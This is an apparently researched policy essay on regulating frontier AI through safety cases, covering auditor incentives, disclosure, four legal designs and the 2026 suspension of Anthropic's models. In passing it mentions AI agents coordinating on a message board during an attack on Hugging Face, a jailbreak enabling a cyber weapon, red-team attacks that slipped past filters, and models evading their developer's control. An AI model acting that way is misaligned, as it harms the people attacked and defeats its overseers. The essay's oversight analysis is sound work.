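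None of this amounts to filing a safety case before deployment. The reports mainly assess the developer's framework and practices, and they are due on a fixed schedule, so several models could come out between reports. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment when a model changes, but the developer can release the model before anyone accepts the result.

The start date is also uncertain. Very large developers have a year to hire a verifier after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client. But the bill sets no deadline for granting that licence, and the duty never begins if no applicant is good enough.

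#### The bill's position in December 2026

The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. By November it had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Vedomosti reports. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

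*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan, whose party will control both chambers from January, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would require more incident reports and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

It would also change the bill's effect on state laws. The July text stops states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but by 29 November she had released only a summary. Companies that supported the bill to get one national rulebook would have less reason to support this version.

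### Audits in Illinois, California and the White House Accord

The dispute matters most to Illinois, which on 6 July 2026 became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to write a safety framework and have it audited begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large developers will then need an outside audit every year. Like the FRONTIER Act's audit, it checks compliance, so it could confirm that Heron's developer kept its promises without showing that the promises were enough.

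California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have had the state's Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. An early version would have let developers use a certificate as a defence if they were sued over harm from the model. That would have given them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The FRONTIER Act instead protects the verifier from lawsuits, which at least gives developers no reward for choosing a lenient one.

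AB 1405, a more modest bill from the same year, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help a regulator notice several complaints about the same firm, but it wouldn't stop a developer from hiring that firm.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that hired a lenient auditor would risk only embarrassment.

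### When the developer pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for its income has a reason to please that company. Few companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's test for very large developers, so each would be an important client. A verifier with five equally paying clients would lose a fifth of its revenue if one left. The FRONTIER Act bars the annual auditor from tying its fee to the result and from having a financial interest in the developer. These rules prevent crude bribery, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year. The bill leaves the details of conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to later regulations.

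The best evidence about this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 plants under the old system, in which the plant chose and paid its auditor. For the other 233, chosen at random, they made several changes:

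- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors knew what their clients needed. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the auditors to report it.

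This is strong evidence that how auditors are hired and paid can ruin an audit, and that a regulator can repair much of the damage. Because the researchers made the changes together, it is harder to say which mattered most. The measurement was also far simpler than judging a safety case. A second engineer can check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, but two honest experts may disagree about whether Heron's safeguards are good enough.

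A central fund would be easy to set up for AI, because New York already plans to charge large developers for its oversight office. Random assignment would be harder, since it needs several verifiers that can assess the same hazard. If only two firms were competent, a regulator could alternate them, so that neither would gain by pleasing a developer it wouldn't assess next time.

Repeating measurements would suit claims with a checkable answer, such as the percentage of attacks a filter stops. If a verifier had falsified ten findings and AISI or CAISI repeated a random fifth of all its findings, the chance of selecting at least one false finding would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier one, but doesn't require a random sample. Officials would probably use the power when they were already suspicious,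 and a verifier with a good reputation might never be checked.

### Evaluators inside the company

Visiting auditors see what the company shows them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI has since arranged for Apollo Research to check, among other things, how OpenAI's models behave during internal use, which an outside reader of a system card cannot check.

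An embedded evaluator might also have limited the attack on Hugging Face. When an OpenAI team first noticed the agents' message board, an outsider with access to the same logs and no product to release might have asked what the agents were doing there. Wijk and colleagues entered OpenAI only after the damage was done.

Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions and hesitate to criticise people they know well. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can narrow their access or ask them to leave, so even an honest evaluator may soften a report to keep the position. Before relying on an embedded evaluator's findings, a regulator would want to know who can dismiss the evaluator and who can edit the report.

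American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs them and moves them to another site after some years. An AI regulator could do the same with evaluators, who would work in the company's offices and read its logs. The company could not end the arrangement if it disliked their results.

### Who may read the filing

If a safety case is published, other readers may find mistakes that even good verifiers miss. A blogger, thezvi, publicly questioned the difference between Anthropic's biology filters for Fable and Opus 5. Publication also lets rival companies learn from each other's safety work and lets outsiders who bear the risk see how the developer justified it.

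But a full safety case is also useful to attackers. The sample entry in Heron's hazard log gives the risk as "unknown" for questions spread over several accounts. A critic would see that a test is unfinished, but an attacker could take the entry as a suggestion. The red team's report would be more dangerous to release, because it would describe the 3 per cent of attacks that got through. Competitors could also learn how Heron's developer chose its training data. The developer has good reasons to keep such details private, but it could give the same reasons when it wants to hide an embarrassing result.

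American chemical regulators faced this problem in the 1990s. EPA planned to put companies' worst-case accident scenarios on the internet with the rest of their risk management plans. Security officials objected that a searchable list of the deadliest plants would help terrorists, and Congress restricted access in 1999. Anyone who shows identification can still read the scenarios in federal reading rooms, for up to ten plants a month, and may take notes but not make copies. People can also look up the plants near their home or workplace.

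Reading rooms would suit the sensitive parts of an AI filing, because an expert could study Heron's argument for a day without a copy spreading online. They would protect AI filings less well than chemical ones, since someone who reads about a chlorine tank still has to reach it, while a jailbreak may be short enough to copy into a notebook. The regulator should therefore exclude working attacks from the room, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness. The EPA's rule also favours people who live near a plant, but Heron has no equivalent local population. It would be better to admit readers who have relevant expertise and no link to a competitor.

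Current AI laws mostly let the developer decide what to redact. Under California's SB 53, a company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted information for five years. The summaries of internal risk that the company sends to the state are exempt from the public-records law.

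In the EU, the AI Office sees much more than the public does. It receives the Model Report, and Article 78 of the AI Act obliges officials to protect the trade secrets in it. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where the summaries are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

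The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish more. A very large developer would have to post a summary of each assessment within 30 days, along with a redacted copy of the report. The permitted redactions are close to California's, but also cover the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". A developer that read that phrase broadly could redact most of a safety case, since Heron's filter and account monitoring are both mechanisms for preventing risk. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could read the full assessment on request, but freedom-of-information law would not apply to the government's copy.

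The rules for the annual compliance audit are unclear. One clause gives those two officials only a redacted report, but another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

If the Attorney General or a participating state's attorney general thinks a redaction in a six-monthly assessment goes too far, the bill requires the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days. Researchers and journalists can't request a review, though they are more likely to notice a flaw in an argument. Letting them do so would take some of the Under Secretary's time, but it wouldn't expose anything, because the disputed text would stay secret until the Under Secretary had ruled.

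## What legal force a filing should have

A law has to specify what happens if the people who read Heron's filing don't believe it. It can do so in four basic ways. Under deposit, the developer only has to submit the filing. Under notice and wait, it may release the model after a set period unless the authority objects. Under acceptance, which works like a licence, it may not release the model until the authority approves. Under liability, nobody judges the filing until the model has harmed someone, and a court then decides whether the developer was careful enough.

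Suppose Heron's developer files its safety case thirty days before the planned release, and the official who reads it finds two gaps. The developer claims that the filter stops 97 per cent of attacks but does not explain what happens when the filter crashes. The hazard log also has an open entry for dangerous questions spread over several accounts. The official knows that the developer hasn't shown Heron to be safe, but she can't show that it is dangerous.

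| Design | What the authority can do | What happens to Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Read the filing and ask questions | The developer releases it on time, whether or not it answers |
| Notice and wait | Object within 30 days | The developer releases it on time unless the official finds the gaps and objects by then |
| Acceptance | Withhold approval | It stays off the market until the developer closes the gaps |
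| Liability | Nothing before release | The developer releases it on time, and the gaps matter only if someone is harmed and sues |

A law can combine these designs. For example, it could require acceptance and still let victims sue.

### Deposit

Requiring companies only to deposit their safety cases doesn't delay deployment, and the regulator can learn from every filing. After reading cases from five companies, an official might notice that only one had tested its filter for crashes, and suggest that the others do the same. Buhl and colleagues add that such filings would help regulators write rules for less advanced models, because the filings would show the best current safety practices.

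The official can do little about the gaps in Heron's case except write a letter. Supporters of deposit could answer that the letter still matters, because managers who ignored a written warning would struggle to convince a court that they had been careful. The letter would have this effect only if the victims' lawyers could get hold of it. A deposit law should therefore require the authority to keep its questions and the developer's answers, and to let a court see them.

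Deposit can also be a first step towards stronger powers, as the history of American drug regulation shows. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that a 1906 law let the federal government inspect medicines on sale and remove them, but did not let it block new ones. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof that a drug worked became compulsory in 1962. The regulator learned a great deal over that time, but crises drove the changes, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that this gradual approach works badly if the worst harms are hard to recover from. Lawmakers who start with deposit could reduce that danger by deciding in advance what would trigger stronger powers. One trigger might be the first filing in which a developer admits that its model could help a novice make a weapon.

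### Notice and wait

A waiting period gives the authority time to stop a bad release and gives the developer a date by which it will have a decision. American merger law works roughly like this. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, or longer if the government asks for more information.

The weakness, as with Josh Gottheimer's bill, is that a developer may deploy its model if the authority doesn't respond in time. If the authority can properly review only two filings in thirty days and three arrive together, the third model goes on sale with its filing unreviewed. Developers might even choose to file in busy months.

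OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, has this weakness. The most capable models would have to be evaluated by CAISI, the government's testing centre, before public release. If CAISI missed the deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. Even if CAISI finished on time and found serious problems, it could only recommend changes. The developer would decide what to do, and would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. This amounts to deposit with a compulsory test, and is weaker than notice and wait because nobody could object.

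In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) calls the result a "well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". She points out that the duty would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. She sees a benefit in not having a single government censor between a company and its release, but she would either fund CAISI well enough to keep up or replace the automatic permission with a short extension.

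With a thirty-day extension, the authority could review all three filings within 45 days. The law could also pause the review period whenever the developer owes an answer. If the official asked about filter crashes on day ten, the remaining twenty days would begin only when she received the test log. A developer that answered quickly would lose little time.

OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working evaluation methods, the state rules would disappear before the federal ones could replace them.

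### Acceptance

Many people who want acceptance for AI have the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. Carpenter and Ezell call its method approval regulation, in which a company must test a product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take a further step. The power to refuse a product lets the regulator insist on good tests, which in turn give it grounds for refusal.

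Requiring approval also changes how companies behave before they file. They test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than they do. Drug companies also try to stay on good terms with the FDA, since much of their future profit depends on drugs it has yet to approve. Heron's developer would have a similar reason to find the filter crashes before filing, because the same officials would read the safety case for Heron's successor.

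Waiting for a review delays a model's benefits. Suppose Heron will bring its users benefits worth $10 billion a year, so a thirty-day wait costs them about $820 million. Suppose also that one model in fifty has a flaw that would lead to $100 billion of damage, and that reviewers catch half of these flaws. Each review then prevents $1 billion of damage on average, which is more than the wait costs. If only one model in a hundred has such a flaw, each review prevents $500 million on average, which is less than the wait costs. Nobody knows the true rate. The $820 million figure is probably too high, since users can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

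#### How well the FDA's method fits AI

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for approving frontier models exist yet. An approved drug is a particular molecule, but people can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools, so a regulator has to decide when it has become a new product. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can measure how often it happens in a large trial. No comparable list of harms exists for AI. Hospitals, funders and outside statisticians also observe drug trials, whereas an AI company can test a model without any outsider knowing.

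A safety case deals with part of the first of these problems by stating which version it covers and which changes require a new case. Regulators can also require complete test records. Carpenter and Ezell note that there may be only a few developers to watch, and that large training runs use so much computing power that outsiders may be able to detect them. The hardest problem is the lack of well-established signs of catastrophic risk, which is a reason for the regulator to begin with the hazards it understands best, such as help with known biological weapons, and to require acceptance only for those.

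#### False reassurance and capture

People may wrongly assume that an accepted model is safe. If the official had overlooked the missing information about crashes and accepted Heron's case, a university might have relied on her decision and dropped its own checks. Buhl and colleagues cite critics who think safety cases give false assurance because it is hard to write a good case or spot a bad one. The authority could publish its reasons for each acceptance, along with the residual risk and anything it did not check. The law could also stop companies from advertising an acceptance or using it as a complete defence in court.

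Acceptance may also depend on promises that nobody enforces. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. If the official accepted Heron on condition that the developer test spread-out questions within three months, the acceptance should lapse automatically unless the results arrive by then.

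Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a danger with both safety cases and fixed rules. Buhl and colleagues suggest that lobbyists may find it easier to influence fixed rules while officials are writing them. Safety cases leave more room for favours in individual decisions, and a regulator that lets companies explain what is safe may never develop its own expertise. Khan adds that a competent AI regulator will have to hire people from the companies, and some of them will later go back. She recommends conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods, and wants the public body to have the final say over test methods. Publishing the reasons for decisions would also help, because outsiders could check whether the regulator treated two companies with the same gap alike.

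#### Full licensing

The campaign group ControlAI wants licensing to start before a model exists. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences: one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, one to run a large data centre, and one to build applications on a licensed model. Nobody could develop or deploy a system without a safety case. The regulator could revoke licences, delete AI systems and pursue criminal charges.

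ControlAI's plan would address harm during training, which acceptance before release cannot, but it would cover a very wide range of activity. The data-centre licence would apply above 10^17 operations per second. A centre of that size would need 10^8 seconds, or more than three years at full speed, to train a single model at the training threshold. ControlAI could reply that a developer might link many such centres, but a rule about linked centres would cover that case with fewer licences. The plan would also ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, however good the argument for its safety.

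### Liability

Under liability, the people who know the model best decide whether to release it, and they pay damages if they were careless. They don't have to wait for a review, and the state doesn't have to hire specialists to read filings in advance. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use a safety case afterwards to assess whether the developer was negligent. If a crash in Heron's filter let through an answer that helped someone make a weapon, the victims' lawyers would soon notice that the filing didn't discuss crashes.

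But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose Heron's developer is worth $100 billion, and the model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 billion. If it cared only about its shareholders, it would refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that eliminated the risk. Compulsory insurance would help, because insurers would want to inspect the safeguards first, but they also limit what they will pay. Khan makes the more basic point that a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack or loss of control. Liability is better suited to harms the company can afford to compensate.

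Fear of lawsuits could also make filings less honest. A lawyer might delete the word "unknown" from Heron's hazard log because it would look bad in court. The law could discourage this by treating a doubt that the developer recorded and acted on as evidence of care, and a doubt it concealed as evidence of negligence. OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors" for developers, but Khan notes that it doesn't set a standard of care or settle who may sue.

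### When a false filing pays

All four designs rely on developers telling the truth. A company that cares only about money will file a false claim unless *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is the company's gain from the false claim.

Suppose the developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue. The largest penalty it could face is $1 million per violation in California and $300 million, or 3 per cent of its revenue, in the EU. The table shows how likely detection must be for each penalty to deter a single false claim.

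| Gain from the false claim | Chance of detection needed with a $1 million penalty | Chance needed with a $300 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 50% | 0.2% |
| $20 million | No chance is high enough | 7% |
| $100 million | No chance is high enough | 33% |
| $500 million | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

If a false claim about the filter let the developer release Heron a month early and make an extra $20 million, the smaller penalty would not deter the developer even if the regulator caught every false claim. The larger penalty would deter it if the regulator caught more than one false claim in fifteen. Both penalties are maximums, however, and if the regulator usually imposed a third of the larger one, it would have to catch one in five.

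Checking filings more often deters false claims in the same way as raising the penalty. If auditors examined a random quarter of all filings and found 90 per cent of the false claims in them, the chance of detection would be 22.5 per cent. A $300 million penalty would then deter any false claim worth less than $67.5 million to the developer, while a $1 million penalty would deter only those worth less than $225,000.

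Stopping sales may deter a company more than either fine. If Heron accounted for half of the developer's revenue, a thirty-day suspension would cost the developer about $410 million in sales. Repeat offenders are also a problem, because a company that has escaped detection once may expect to again. Anthropic has proposed fines that are tied to global revenue and rise with each violation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

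The arithmetic applies to deliberate lies, but the earlier false claim about Heron's filter was an honest mistake. To deter such carelessness, the law has to penalise developers for false claims they believed but should have checked.

### Which companies have to file

Most AI laws cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes covering large companies instead, identified, for example, by their yearly spending on AI research and development. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed computing threshold covers more and more models that are far from the frontier. The paper's example is SB 1047, a Californian bill from 2024, whose drafters tried to fix this problem by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million. A threshold for one model's training also misses much of what makes a system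 powerful, since companies now combine several models with other software and use more computing power to run them.

The United States already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the same approach would let an AI regulator look at dangers that have little to do with any particular model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

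Their proposal concerns which companies the law should cover and leaves open how strict it should be, so it would fit any of the four designs. They also accept that some duties will concern individual models. Heron's developer could therefore have to file because of its spending, but the filing would be about Heron. The approach would miss a small company that made a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by fine-tuning open weights. A regulator could close that gap by also requiring a filing for any model above a set capability threshold, but it would first have to find out that the model exists.

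A spending threshold also reduces the advantage that filing gives to large firms. If a safety case cost $20 million to prepare, that would be 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 4 per cent for one earning $500 million. Khan compares audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Published examples of accepted cases would lower the cost for newcomers, who could copy the structure and focus on how their model differed.

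Developers in other countries may not file. Carpenter and Ezell warn that places with looser rules could attract laboratories and data centres. A government can require a filing from anyone who sells a model in its market, wherever they trained it, so developers could not avoid filing just by moving their laboratories. But the government can do little about a foreign company that publishes weights for anyone to download, and every delay at home gives foreign rivals time to catch up.

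Looser rules abroad don't always weaken stricter ones. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe long regulated medicines less strictly than the United States did, but moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider European rules stricter. But national rivalry over AI is more intense than it was over medicines, so the same convergence may not happen.

### Washington's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

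In June 2026 the American government halted two frontier models although it had no system for filing safety cases. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

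The legal basis was export control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the order as an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country.

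It is doubtful that this covers using a model online. A customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The regulation cited in the letter also concerns particular countries, whereas the order applied to all foreigners. Commerce could argue that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. But its rules don't treat the mere possibility of access to a technology as a release, so the Harvard essay calls the legal support "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein (2026), writing in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* before the letter became public, considered the framework plausible on its face but also doubted that remote use was an export. One company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

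The two sides also disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and that the government had given details only verbally. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that Anthropic argued the same standard would halt all new frontier models, because probably no company can prevent every jailbreak.

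With an accepted safety case, both sides could have judged the jailbreak against the case's claims. If Fable's case had included a prediction that users would find narrow jailbreaks and an explanation of why other safeguards would limit the harm, the government would have had to show that this jailbreak was worse than the case allowed for. If the case had included a claim that nobody could get useful help with a cyberattack, one working example would have been grounds to reopen it. The public did not have the claim or the evidence.

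Commerce improvised an acceptance procedure after the models were already in use. 9to5Mac reports that officials spent two weeks evaluating the models with Anthropic. The company agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity. These conditions are sensible, but no published standard set them out in advance or specifies whether Anthropic's competitors must meet them. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

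### Anthropic's draft bill and the administration's objections

Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October 2026, would make such orders much harder to issue. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other department or agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The judge could order a halt only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

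Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private draft of a bill that would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each company and its models, and would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The bill builds on Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

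This is close to deposit with an emergency stop, one of the four designs. The official's doubts about Heron would not be enough to delay its release, because a missing crash test does not prove an imminent risk. The draft also seems to set a higher bar for intervention than the June framework, in which Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model without first going to a judge.

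A judge is a reasonable protection against political favouritism, especially for a company that has already been in a dispute with the government. But the law could let the judge order a short delay if Commerce showed only that a developer had failed to answer a serious question about its safety case. The judge would not have to decide whether a disaster was imminent. Heron's developer could end the delay by producing the crash log.

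The Trump administration objects to mandatory rules in general. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would withdraw the previous administration's export controls on AI, saying they would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The administration has mostly relied on voluntary pledges, and its June 2026 order on frontier models ruled out compulsory licensing. CNA reports that President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces".

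This objection is strong against acceptance, because a slow regulator could keep a useful model off the market for months. It is much weaker against deposit, which delays nothing and mostly requires companies to submit reasoning they should already have. The June suspension also showed that companies can face sudden restrictions even without mandatory safety rules. Just Security suggests that, unless the government considers broader safety regulation, Commerce may be limited to private, one-off orders like this one. Anthropic lost access to its two best models for 19 days, with no warning and no published standard to meet. Many developers might prefer a thirty-day wait they could plan a release around.
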